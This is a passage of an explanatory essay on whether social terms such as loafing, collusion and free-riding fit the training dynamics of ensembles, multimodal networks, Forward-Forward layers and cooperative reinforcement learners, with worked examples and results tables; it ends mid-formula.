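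No longer sampling the subnetworks with the fewest blocks also raised accuracy, from 80.04% to 80.50%. If loafing were the problem, those subnetworks would most need supervision.

The extra term could help without correcting any shortage of effort. It requires the same weights to work at several depths, which may rule out solutions that fit the training images but fail on new ones. Ye and colleagues suggest instead that shallow subnetworks correspond roughly to the simpler terms of a polynomial, which matter most for accuracy. Under either explanation, ordinary training already gave every weight full credit for its effect on the whole network's loss, and stimulative training changes the loss itself.

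### Ensembles trained on their joint loss

An ensemble usually predicts better than its members because their errors differ and partly cancel out. Engineers normally train each member separately, with its own loss, and average the predictions afterwards. Training all the members together on the loss of the averaged prediction often works worse, even though that is the prediction people will use.

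*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared independent and joint training on ImageNet with eight kinds of network. An ensemble of five ResNet-18s scored 68.10% when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. Independent training scored higher in all eight comparisons, by between 4 and 14 points.

Their explanation starts from a decomposition of the loss. Let *M* members make predictions *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ of a target *y*, and let *f̄* be the average prediction. With squared error, three quantities matter:

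- The ensemble loss is the error of the average, (*f̄* − *y*)².
- The average individual loss is the mean of the members' own errors, (*f*ⱼ − *y*)².
- The diversity is the mean of (*f*ⱼ − *f̄*)², which measures how far the members spread around their average.

The three always satisfy

ensemble loss = average individual loss − diversity.

Jeffares and colleagues extend this to nearly any smooth loss by defining diversity as the difference between the other two quantities, and they show that this difference still behaves like a measure of spread.

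Suppose the target is 10 and there are two members.

| Predictions | Average | Average individual loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and 16 | 10 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The ensemble is exactly right both times. The derivative of the ensemble loss with respect to either prediction is *f̄* − 10, which is zero both times, so joint training does not change the predictions. In independent training, the derivative for each member is *f*ⱼ − 10. For predictions of 4 and 16 this gives −6 and 6, so gradient descent moves both toward 10.

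According to Jeffares and colleagues, this freedom leads jointly trained members to shift their predictions in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel in the average. Measured diversity rises even though the members have not learned anything different from one another, and the ensemble does poorly on new data. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

They tested the idea with a loss that moves gradually from independent to joint training:

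average individual loss − β · diversity.

Training is independent when β is 0 and joint when β is 1. On four regression datasets, three expected signs of collusion appeared as β approached 1. Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and then rose steeply, often to well above the ensemble's own error. Around half of this diversity came from constant offsets, with some members always predicting too high and others too low. Removing a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members after training harmed these ensembles far more than independently trained ones.

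In a further test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between the loss on training images and the loss on new ones was much larger for the jointly trained ensembles. Their training loss also fell more slowly, so part of the trouble may be that the joint problem is harder to solve.

### Who gains from the collusion

When companies collude to fix prices, they make more money at their customers' expense. But neither an ensemble nor its members gain when two predictions move from 9 and 11 to 4 and 16, because the ensemble loss stays at zero and each member's individual loss rises from 1 to 36.

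Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general form in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. If the joint prediction stays the same, any increase in diversity must come with an equal increase in the average individual loss. Under the decomposition, greater diversity therefore doesn't by itself lower a jointly trained ensemble's loss on its training data.

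If β were greater than 1, spreading the predictions apart would lower the loss. With β at 1.5, predictions of 9 and 11 give a loss of −0.5, while 4 and 16 give −18, so training would drive the two predictions apart without limit. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this breakdown can occur for a wide range of losses whenever β exceeds 1. With β at 0.9, the same two pairs give 0.1 and 3.6, so training still pulls the members together. At exactly 1, spreading neither raises nor lowers the loss. This may help explain why diversity rose so steeply near that value, since the pull keeping the predictions close was disappearing.

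The constant offsets, which make up about half of the suspicious diversity, can't have directly caused the poor results either. They sum to zero across the members, so subtracting them leaves the finished ensemble's prediction unchanged on every example.

Offsets that vary from one example to the next could do more harm, because they may cancel on the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose the correct value for a new example is 10, and the higher member's offset shrinks by a tenth. Predictions of 9 and 11 become 9 and 10.9, and the average is off by 0.05. Predictions of 4 and 16 become 4 and 15.4, and the average is off by 0.3. Joint training could plausibly damage an ensemble this way. The whole ensemble would fit its training data but do worse on new data, which is a failure to generalise and not a conflict among the members, since they all share one loss.

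High diversity does not always worsen predictions. On one of the four datasets, about Facebook posts, diversity rose sharply but the ensemble's error on new data hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues think a single feature in that dataset contains nearly all the useful information, so the ensemble had little to gain from genuine diversity.

Engineers get better results by giving each ensemble member a separate loss, and this remedy is also the opposite of what moral hazard would call for. Partners who shirk need pay tied more closely to the partnership's total output, but joint training already uses the whole ensemble's loss for every member.

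### When joint training works

Whether joint training helps an ensemble depends heavily on the size of its members. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, trained 256 tiny networks, with four hidden units each, to recognise items of clothing. Independent training gave an error rate of 16.3%. A loss weighted 95% toward the joint objective lowered this to 10.3%, close to the 10.2% of a single network with the same total number of weights. But four large DenseNets on CIFAR-100 had an error rate of 17.8% when trained independently and 22.1% when trained jointly.

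Tiny networks can produce offsetting errors as easily as large ones, because adding a constant to each output is enough. The difference therefore suggests overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. Tiny networks have little capacity to overfit and can improve considerably by working together, while several large networks trained jointly amount to one enormous network. Webb and colleagues offer another explanation, that in ensembles of large networks one member learns quickly while the others stagnate, as also happens in some networks with several branches.

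Özdogan and colleagues found that joint training succeeded on a different kind of group. They trained a network to identify speech sounds from recordings of brain activity taken outside the skull. Because such recordings are very noisy, they averaged the network's scores over many recordings of the same sound. With groups of 100 recordings, joint training on the averaged scores gave 64.1% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for training on single recordings and averaging the predictions afterwards. Joint training was the best of six methods in six of seven settings, but it did worse than averaging afterwards in the seventh, where a participant imagined saying digits.

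The jointly trained networks made more extreme predictions from single recordings, much as members of a jointly trained ensemble do. When identifying words, they were less accurate than ordinary networks on single recordings but more accurate on groups of recordings. Özdogan and colleagues conclude that diversity learned under a joint loss can carry over to new data, and that the failures on ImageNet probably come from the particular networks or problems.

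This result shows that a joint loss need not be harmful, but it doesn't establish what went wrong in ordinary ensembles. The experiment used one network for all the recordings, so no recording had its own weights that could acquire a permanent offset. Five separately initialised ResNets can diverge much more freely.

Other recent work suggests that an ensemble's overall performance is a useful guide when measured on data its members have not trained on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, mostly trained the members independently but chose some settings, such as when to stop training, according to the ensemble's performance on held-out data. This generally matched or improved on choosing each member's settings separately. It can help, for example, to let members overfit slightly if their errors then differ more. Measuring the same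 objective on different data could fix a problem of generalisation but would not remove a conflict of interests among the members.

Designers of models for tabular data have meanwhile kept separate losses. *TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) combines 32 submodels that share most of their weights. The submodels were weak and overfitted individually, but their average predicted well, and the model outperformed earlier deep-learning methods across 46 datasets. Here too, a submodel could score poorly alone and still be useful to the ensemble. *LoMETab* (2026) takes the same approach, giving each member its own loss so that members can specialise even though they share much of the network.

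### The case for keeping the social words

The best argument for using the words "loafing" and "collusion" is that they proved useful. Ye and colleagues turned two remedies from social psychology into a loss function and obtained more accurate networks. Jeffares and colleagues used the idea of collusion to correctly predict what would happen when they removed offsets or members. The words also draw attention to relations among the parts, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

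An analogy can suggest a good experiment without being the right explanation of the result. Engineers had already arrived at similar techniques without the loafing analogy. Methods for choosing network designs involved training subnetworks with shared weights, in some cases with a larger network as the teacher. Ye and colleagues acknowledge these methods and propose that loafing may explain why they work, but the designers' wish for small models that worked by themselves is enough to explain why they trained the subnetworks.

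Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out random members during training. If members depend on particular partners to cancel their errors, this should make that cancellation unreliable. They trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, leaving out up to 60% of the members at each step. Diversity fell, as they had hoped, but the ensemble became no more accurate. Each member had missed a large part of the training data and was weaker as a result, which cancelled the benefit.

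## Multimodal networks in which one branch learns little

A multimodal network takes several kinds of input, called modalities, such as the pictures and sound of a video. It commonly has a separate branch, or encoder, for each modality and a final part that combines the branches' outputs into one prediction. A single loss trains the whole network. Since each branch receives information the others lack, the network should do better than any branch could alone.

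A multimodal network often does worse than a network trained on only one of its inputs. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, trained networks on CREMA-D, a collection of short clips in which actors express six emotions. A network that used only pictures classified 68.23% of the test clips correctly, while one that used pictures and sound reached 65.1%. The visual branch of the joint network, tested by itself, scored 36.71%.

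Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) call this weakening "modality laziness" in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*. An earlier version, from 2021, was subtitled *Everybody's business is nobody's business*, a proverb about free-riding. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) instead use the term in their title, *Modality Competition*. "Laziness" suggests that a branch spares itself effort, and "competition" that the branches are rivals, but the arithmetic of the shared loss explains the effect without assuming either.

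### Little error left to correct

Suppose a network chooses between two classes by adding the scores from its two branches, where a positive score favours the correct class. If the scores sum to *s*, the logistic loss is log(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). Its derivative with respect to either branch's score has magnitude 1/(1 + *e*ˢ), which is also the probability the network gives to the wrong class.

When both scores are 0, this derivative is 0.5. When the first branch's score reaches 4 and the second's is still 0, the derivative is 0.018 for both branches. Backpropagation multiplies this number by the rates of change inside each branch, so the second branch learns about 28 times more slowly than at the start.

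The second branch learns little because there is almost no error left for it to correct, not because it is withholding effort. At the start, raising its score from 0 to 1 would have lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.313, but now it would lower the loss only from 0.018 to 0.007. The second branch still receives a strong signal on examples that the first branch gets badly wrong. If the first branch scores −4, for instance, the derivative is 0.982.

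A difference in learning speed can leave one branch far behind. If each branch multiplies its input by one weight that starts at zero, and the inputs are 3 and 1, the first branch's score rises nine times as fast as the second's. With very small steps, the second score is 0.4 when the first reaches 3.6. Trained alone for the same number of steps, the second branch would have reached 1.63. Its score keeps rising in joint training, but it takes about 200,000 times as many steps to reach 1.63 as it would alone.

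Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement*, derive the same dependence for networks with many classes. Every branch's gradient contains the factor *p* − *y*, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Early in training, the branch with the clearer signal has the larger gradient. The final layer's weights on that branch also grow faster, which enlarges its gradient further. Later, *p* − *y* approaches zero, and every branch's gradient shrinks with it. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) points out that this happens even if the weaker branch still represents its input poorly.

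### Features that joint training does not reach

As with the subnetworks cut out of residual networks, a branch's low score does not by itself prove that the branch learned little. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing each trained branch and training a new linear classifier on its output. They used two datasets, VGG-Sound, with videos of 309 kinds of sound, and UCF101, with videos of 101 kinds of human action.

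| Branch | Accuracy after joint training | Accuracy after separate training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, pictures | 15.56% | 23.17% |
| VGG-Sound, sound | 43.44% | 45.15% |
| UCF101, pictures | 75.66% | 77.08% |
| UCF101, motion | 48.08% | 74.99% |

Every branch was worse after joint training, and two were much worse. Changing the optimiser did not remove the effect on VGG-Sound.

The theorem treats training as collecting features, each of which predicts the correct class for some fraction of the examples. It assumes that a network learns the most widely useful features first and stops when it makes no errors on the training data. Under these assumptions, jointly trained branches learn no more features in total than either branch would learn alone. In one example, two branches have three features each. The branches learn all six when trained separately, but only three when trained jointly,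 because three are enough for the training set. The other three could still have helped with new examples.

But separate training can miss features that depend on how the inputs relate to each other. Du and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which neither input alone revealed the answer. Networks with one input scored about 51%, close to guessing, while a joint network scored 92%. On real data, the better method depends on the dataset. On UCF101, averaging the predictions of separately trained networks gave 86.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for joint training. On VGG-Sound, joint training did better, with 49.5% compared with 46.1%.

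### How one branch gets ahead

The theorem assumes an order of learning, and Huang and colleagues show how gradient descent can produce such an order. In their simplified data, each modality contains a characteristic signal for every class. The signal is strong in most examples but too weak to identify the class in a small fraction of them. Each branch is a single layer of neurons, and the network adds the branches' outputs.

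In the first phase of training, the weights are small and random, and a few neurons happen to align slightly with the signal for a class. Let Γ be the best alignment that any neuron in a branch has with that signal. Each step changes it approximately as follows:

Γ → Γ + η*A*Γ*q*⁻¹, where the exponent on the last Γ is *q* − 1.

Here η is the learning rate, *A* is roughly constant, and *q* is at least 3 and depends on the shape of the neurons' response near zero. If *q* is 3, alignment grows at a rate proportional to its square, so a small lead widens quickly. If two branches have the same *A* and start at alignments of 0.011 and 0.010, then with small steps the second is only at about 0.1 when the first reaches 1.

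In the second phase, the leading branch reduces the loss, while the other stays near its starting level until training has almost converged. Which branch leads depends on each branch's signal strength and random starting weights, and can differ from class to class. Even a modality with a much weaker signal has some chance of leading.

The joint network still ends with no errors on the training data. On new data, its error rate is approximately *p*₁μ₁ + *p*₂μ₂, where *p* is a branch's probability of leading and μ is the fraction of examples in which its signal is too weak. If the branches are equally likely to lead and the fractions are 1% and 3%, the joint network's error rate is about 2%, compared with 1% for the better branch trained alone. A network that used both signals fully could do better still, since it would be likely to err only when both were weak.

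Huang and colleagues also prove that the branch left behind, when used alone, has an error rate of at least 1/*K* with *K* classes. This bound is much weaker than the almost random guessing they describe. With 100 classes, it guarantees only that the error rate is at least 1%, while guessing would give 99%. Their experiment provides more direct evidence that the branch learns little. In a network that classified items from images and text, the image branch's accuracy fell to zero on some classes that an image-only network could partly recognise. The joint network also did worse than one trained on text alone.

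The branch that learns first may not be the more useful one. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which learning the first modality reduces the loss less than learning the second. Something similar may happen on CREMA-D. Accuracy was 68.23% with pictures alone and 62.18% with sound alone, but after joint training the visual branch scored 36.71% and the sound branch 59.62%. Network design also matters. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) calculates that a simplified network learns from only one modality for longer when its branches join at a deeper layer.

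The effect can also occur in a network without separate branches. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with two classes of points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with weight decay, that strengthening one feature can reduce the network's final response to another. The neglected feature may therefore stay weak even at the minimum of the training loss.

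### Attempts to restore the balance

Many engineers have tried to help the weaker branch by slowing the stronger one, but Wei and colleagues point out that joint training weakens the stronger branch too. They prove that joining two branches reduces the gradient to both, as long as each already favours the correct class. For example, if two branches each score 2, the derivative for each is 0.018, compared with 0.119 for either branch alone.

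One proposed remedy gives each branch its own classification loss and uses the joint loss only to train the part that combines them. On CREMA-D, this raised the whole network's accuracy from 65.1% to 77.48%. OGM-GE, a well-known method that slows the leading branch, raised it to 68.82% and made the sound branch slightly worse. As with ensembles, separate losses do the opposite of what a cure for shirking would do.

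Yang and colleagues focus on late training, when the leading branch's output keeps changing in ways that hardly affect the prediction. Their method suppresses these changes, and they report better accuracy than earlier methods on most datasets. It is less clear why this would help the weaker branch. By their equations, a change that doesn't affect the prediction doesn't affect *p* − *y* either, so suppressing it gives the weaker branch no additional error to learn from.

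*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) tested several rebalancing methods on two video datasets, CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI. The task was to judge a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face. Compared with ordinary joint training, the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 7.64 percentage points to a gain of 1.16, with each result averaged over five runs. No method was reliably better than joint training.

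They argue that these methods measure how quickly a branch fits the training data, which is different from how useful it is on new data. Two artificial tasks support this:

- In one task, neither input was informative alone but the two together were. Rebalancing reduced accuracy from 88% to 76%.
- In the other, the input that the network learned faster was also genuinely useful. Slowing its branch reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4%. When Kaffeza and colleagues made the fast input misleading on new data, the method slowed it in the same way, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%.

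Their sentiment experiments used small networks and data in which the words carry most of the information, so rebalancing may work better elsewhere. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) reports a 2.31-point gain on CREMA-D from combining a new method with OGM-GE. On two sentiment datasets dominated by text, the combination made no difference beyond the variation between runs, and in some other settings it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 4.6 points.

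### Free-riding without a saving

The weaker branch resembles a free rider on a public good. Suppose two neighbours share a dark street and a lamp costs 100. The first lamp would be worth 150 to each of them, and a second would be worth 60 to each. If one neighbour buys the first lamp, the other won't buy a second, because it would be worth only 60 to the buyer, even though it would be worth 120 to the two of them together.

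In the network, too, one contribution reduces the value of the next. But the second branch saves nothing by contributing less, and its derivative measures the benefit to the whole network, which corresponds to the 120 and not the 60. If the branch can still reduce the training loss, the gradient keeps pushing it to do so, however slowly. The branch's contribution is also not hidden from backpropagation.

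A weak branch may not hurt the network's performance on its training data. In both Du and colleagues' theorem and Huang and colleagues' model, training ends with no errors on that data. The weak branch does harm when people use the network on new examples or without one of its inputs. If the microphone failed, for instance, the jointly trained CREMA-D network would have to rely on its weak visual branch, although separate training could have produced one nearly twice as accurate. Zhang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) regard missing inputs as an extreme case of modality laziness. In *Multimodal Representation Learning by Alternating Unimodal Adaptation*, they train the branches in turn, so that no branch learns from an error that another has already reduced.

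Engineers can also compute the training loss with some inputs missing. Du and colleagues randomly removed one branch's features during some training steps, so only the other branch could reduce the error in those steps. Accuracy on VGG-Sound rose from 49.46% to 51.37%, compared with 49.83% for ordinary dropout, which removes individual features at random.

However, a branch that learns little from an uninformative input may be contributing as much as it should. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026) includes, in its survey of balancing methods, an argument that perfectly balanced learning is not always best. *Gradient Starvation* also notes that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable on new data.

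## Layers trained on their own local scores

The branches of a multimodal network share one loss, so none of them has its own payoff. Geoffrey Hinton proposed Forward-Forward training in 2022 as an alternative to backpropagation. It gives each layer a separate loss, and no error signal passes back from later layers to earlier ones.

The name refers to two forward passes through the network, which replace the usual forward and backward passes. In one pass the network receives an image with its correct label, and in the other an image with a wrong label. Each layer has a score called goodness, which in the original method is the sum of its units' squared activities. A layer with two units whose activities are 1 and 2, for example, has a goodness of 5. Training raises each layer's goodness for correct labels and lowers it for wrong ones. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write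 one layer's loss as

−log σ(*G*⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − *G*⁻).

Here *G*⁺ and *G*⁻ are the layer's goodness for the correct and the wrong label, θ is a threshold, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). If θ is 3 and the layer's goodness is 3 for both labels, the loss is 1.39. If *G*⁺ rises to 5 and *G*⁻ falls to 1, the loss is 0.25.

To classify a new image, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness across the layers, as *Mono-Forward* (2025) describes.

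In this design, a layer could copy its input and get the same goodness as the layer before it without learning anything new. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) notes that layers often learn to copy if nothing prevents it. The usual safeguard is to rescale each layer's activities to a standard overall size before passing them on. The next layer then receives the same input whether the original activities were 1 and 2 or 10 and 20.

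Hinton's original networks classified at most about 59% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, reached 91.3% with an improved version, but a matching network trained by backpropagation scored 2.4 points higher. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 5.9 points.

### When a layer's score includes earlier success

Some designers let each layer's score include the scores of other layers, so that the layers work together better. *NetworkFF* (2025), for example, adds a weighted sum of the other layers' goodness to each layer's own. Yousefiramandi (2026), in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, shows that counting earlier layers' success in a later layer's score weakens the later layer's training, and calls this "layer free-riding".

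Let *m* be a layer's margin on one example, meaning its goodness for the correct label minus its goodness for a wrong one. Let *P* be the sum of the margins that earlier layers have achieved on the same example. The layer's loss is

log(1 + exp(−β(*m* + γ*P*))),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, β sets how steep the loss is, and γ sets how much the earlier margins count. With γ at 0, the loss depends only on the layer's own margin. Yousefiramandi proves that counting the earlier margins multiplies the gradient of this loss by

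*R* = (1 + exp(β*m*)) / (1 + exp(β(*m* + γ*P*))).

Suppose β is 4, γ is 0.7 and the layer's own margin is 0. If *P*, the sum of the earlier margins, is 1, then *R* is 2/(1 + exp(2.8)), so the gradient is 11% of what it would be without the earlier margins. If *P* is 2, it is only 0.7%. When neither *P* nor the layer's own margin is negative, *R* lies between exp(−βγ*P*) and twice that, so the gradient shrinks exponentially as *P* grows. On examples that the earlier layers get wrong, *R* can exceed 1. If *P* is −0.5, the later layer's gradient is 1.6 times as large as it would be without the earlier margins.

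As in multimodal networks, the gradient shrinks because little error remains. If γ is 1, the last layer's loss depends on the sum of all the margins, which also determines the network's prediction. A weak gradient then correctly indicates that a larger margin from the last layer would make little difference.

Yousefiramandi measured the effect in networks made of four blocks, each with its own loss. The free-riding index is the average fraction of the gradient that is lost, counting any example where *R* exceeds 1 as zero. With γ at 0.7, the index was 0.930, 0.952 and 0.955 at blocks 1, 2 and 3 of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The first block, block 0, has no earlier margins to count, so its index is always zero.

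The later blocks also achieved smaller margins of their own:

| Weight on earlier margins | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1.75 | 2.26 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| γ = 0.7 | 1.76 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.67 |
| γ = 1 | 1.74 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

### Repairs that hardly change accuracy

If idle later blocks were holding the network back, making them do more should improve its predictions. Yousefiramandi tried several ways of doing this, the simplest of which is to set γ to 0. Another, called gating, counts earlier goodness mainly on examples where it is low. A third calculates how much of the gradient the earlier margins have removed and adds a term to the loss to restore that amount.

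The table shows CIFAR-100 results averaged over three runs. Separation is the last block's average margin over wrong labels chosen to be difficult. The final column gives the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the finished network's features.

| Training method | Separation in last block | Accuracy | Accuracy with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier margins count (γ = 0.7) | 0.96 | 66.78% | 68.51% |
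| Gating | 1.71 | 66.35% | 68.44% |
| Earlier margins ignored (γ = 0) | 4.78 | 66.37% | 68.54% |
| Missing gradient restored | 5.61 | 65.73% | 68.24% |

Ignoring the earlier margins increased separation fivefold, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Restoring the missing gradient lowered accuracy by about one point, and the new classifier recovered most of that loss. In an eight-block network trained on CIFAR-10, the last block's separation was 0.15 when earlier margins counted fully and 6.94 with gating, about 45 times as high. With a new classifier, accuracy rose from 86.79% to 86.84%.

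The design of the network mattered far more. Forward-Forward training reached only 29.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a plain convolutional network, but 89.03% with a simplified version of the network Yousefiramandi had designed for Forward-Forward. Backpropagation reached 90.08% with the plain network and 93.85% with the simplified one.

It is also unclear how much the shrinking gradient explains the weak later blocks. The networks with γ at 0.7 had an extra loss on each block's own margin, which Yousefiramandi had added to counteract free-riding. Removing it from a small CIFAR-10 network raised the last block's separation from 0.75 to 4.88, even though the free-riding index there stayed above 0.95. Yousefiramandi had predicted the opposite. Other terms in each block's loss also depended only on that block's goodness, and they may have kept the last block learning. However, separation still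 collapsed in another network that had γ at 1 and lacked the extra loss.

### Moving evidence between blocks

Accuracy can stay the same because the network adds up goodness across blocks before it chooses a label. Suppose a network has two blocks with the following scores.

| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong label | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Block 1 has a margin of 0 and seems to contribute nothing. If one point of the correct label's goodness moves from block 0 to block 1, both blocks have a margin of 1, but the totals are still 4 and 2, so the prediction doesn't change. Yousefiramandi redistributed the scores of a trained CIFAR-100 network in this way and raised the last block's share of the goodness from 14% to 98% without changing any of the 10,000 test predictions.

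Retraining a network redistributes scores and also changes some of its predictions. Networks trained with γ at 0, with gating, and with γ at 0.7 disagreed with one another on about 13% of the test images. When two of them disagreed, each was right about as often as the other, so their overall accuracy was similar. The experiment showed this balance, but the arithmetic of adding scores doesn't guarantee it.

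The later blocks may have had little to add. In the eight-block networks with gating, the first block alone came within 0.3 points of the whole network's accuracy on held-out images, although the last block separated correct from wrong labels very well. Chen found similar redundancy in a network whose layers did not use one another's scores. The predictions of its last three layers differed from each other on only 3% to 6% of test images.

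### Own payoffs without a cost of effort

Each Forward-Forward layer has its own payoff, because it is trained on its own loss. That loss doesn't measure the layer's effect on later layers, so it can fall while the network gets worse. In *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026), adding four layers to a three-layer network trained with the plain versions of the method lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs. Extra layers did help on handwritten digits.

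But a layer loses nothing by producing a larger margin. In Yousefiramandi's formula, counting earlier margins makes the gradient smaller but never reverses it, so a larger margin always lowers the layer's loss. By contrast, a partner who receives half the output gains by cutting effort from 1 to 1/2.

Weight decay is closer to a private cost here than under a shared loss, because training balances the decay on a layer's weights against that layer's own loss. Yousefiramandi trained the networks with AdamW, which can apply such decay, but the gradient would shrink in the same way without any decay.

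The training algorithm computes each layer's goodness separately, so an idle layer's margin isn't hidden from it. The idleness also hardly harms the network, because accuracy barely changes when each block receives full credit for its own margin. So the answer is clearly yes only to the question of whether layers have their own payoffs.

### Early layers that discard what later layers need

A more damaging fault of local training is that early layers can discard information that later layers need. Suppose the first layer can pass on only two of three features. Feature A predicts the correct one of two categories 80% of the time. Features B and C are useless separately but together determine the category, through a calculation that only the second layer can perform. A loss on the first layer's own predictions favours keeping A, which limits the whole network to 80% accuracy. Backpropagation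 can train the first layer to keep B and C, because the gradient that reaches the first layer depends on how the second layer uses them.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, observed this kind of loss in a ResNet-32. They divided the network into modules and trained each through its own classifier, with an ordinary classification loss rather than a goodness score and no gradient passing between modules. The error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.37% with backpropagation through the whole network to 10.30% with two modules and 24.59% with sixteen.

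The first modules did very well by their own measure: a simple classifier could read the category from their output more accurately than from the same layers of the normally trained network. But when Wang and colleagues trained larger networks to recover information from each layer's output, they found that the first few modules had lost much of the information relevant to the category, which the normally trained network preserved through all its layers. Adding a loss that rewarded modules for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image largely closed the gap in final accuracy.

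More recent experiments also suggest that the lack of communication between layers causes much of the loss in accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a Forward-Forward loss and varied how many layers the gradients could pass through. Accuracy was 53% when every layer trained separately, 68% when gradients could pass within groups of three, and 79% when they could pass through all twelve. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%, so the type of loss probably mattered too. Wu and colleagues also say that separate training does poorly because each layer's inputs keep changing as earlier layers train, and because the outputs for different images become too similar in deeper layers.

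Wider layers can help, perhaps because they have room for features that are not immediately useful. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) trained networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next. Making an eight-layer network 16 times as wide raised its final accuracy by 12.01 points, compared with 0.07 points when the same network was trained by backpropagation. The gap between the two methods narrowed partly because the wide backpropagation networks got worse late in training. Mansur and Zylberberg didn't directly measure how much information each layer discarded.

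This fault comes closer to moral hazard than idle later layers do. The early layer has its own reward, the loss that trains it doesn't measure its usefulness to later layers, and the whole network does worse. Keeping B and C would make the layer's own predictions less accurate, so it would lose reward, but this loss differs from a worker's effort. The network doesn't need the first layer's predictions to be accurate, so their decline does it no harm, whereas a worker's fatigue counts when deciding what is best for a team. The early layer is more like a salesperson who earns commission on each sale and nothing for passing useful notes to colleagues, and who might neglect the notes even if never tired.

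A better reward can reduce the problem without restoring the shared gradient. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models in separate modules, each of which learned to predict the next piece of text. Normally each module has its own final step that turns its output into a prediction. *SOLO* instead gave the earlier modules a read-only copy of the last module's final step, so they learned to produce output that this step could use. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and two modules averaged 43.8% accuracy on six language tests with separate final steps, 45.4% with the shared one and 45.9% with ordinary backpropagation.

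## Teams of reinforcement learners that share one reward

Forward-Forward training deliberately removes the error signal between layers, whereas in reinforcement learning part of the error signal is missing from the start. An agent, a program that chooses actions, acts in an environment such as a game and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is a network that gives each possible action a probability. Backpropagation works inside the policy, but it can't carry derivatives from the reward back to the action, because the environment returns only the reward and not how it would have changed with a slightly different action.

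Agents that work as a team often receive the same reward. If a team of two scores a point, both agents get a reward of 1, no matter which one earned it.

### One reward for every action

Policy-gradient methods replace the missing derivative with trial and error. Each agent picks an action at random according to its policy's probabilities, and training then makes that action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The update to agent *i* after one trial is proportional to

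*R* · ∇ log π*ᵢ*(*a*ᵢ).

Here *R* is the team's reward, *π*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is the probability agent *i*'s policy gave to the chosen action, and ∇ is the derivatives with respect to that agent's weights. Every agent's update contains the same *R*.

Suppose two agents each press a button with probability 1/2, and the reward is the number of buttons pressed. If each agent's probability of pressing is a sigmoid of a single weight, the derivative of the log-probability of its action with respect to that weight is 0.5 when it presses and −0.5 when it does not.

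| First agent | Second agent | Reward | Update to first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | Presses | 2 | +1 |
| Presses | Does nothing | 1 | +0.5 |
| Does nothing | Presses | 1 | −0.5 |
| Does nothing | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

When only the second agent presses, the first agent receives a reward for its partner's work, so training makes it more likely to do nothing again. But the four updates average +0.25, which is exactly the derivative of the expected reward, so on average training makes the first agent more likely to press.

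The average stays correct in a larger team while the noise grows. Engineers usually subtract the average reward from *R* to reduce the noise. With that correction, the average update in the button game is still 0.25, and its standard deviation is 0.25 with two agents, 0.75 with ten and 2.5 with 101. A team of 101 therefore needs 100 times as many trials as a team of two to estimate the derivative equally well. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the general pattern, which they take from *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021). The variance of one agent's update is roughly

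σ²(own) + (*N* − 1) · σ²(others),

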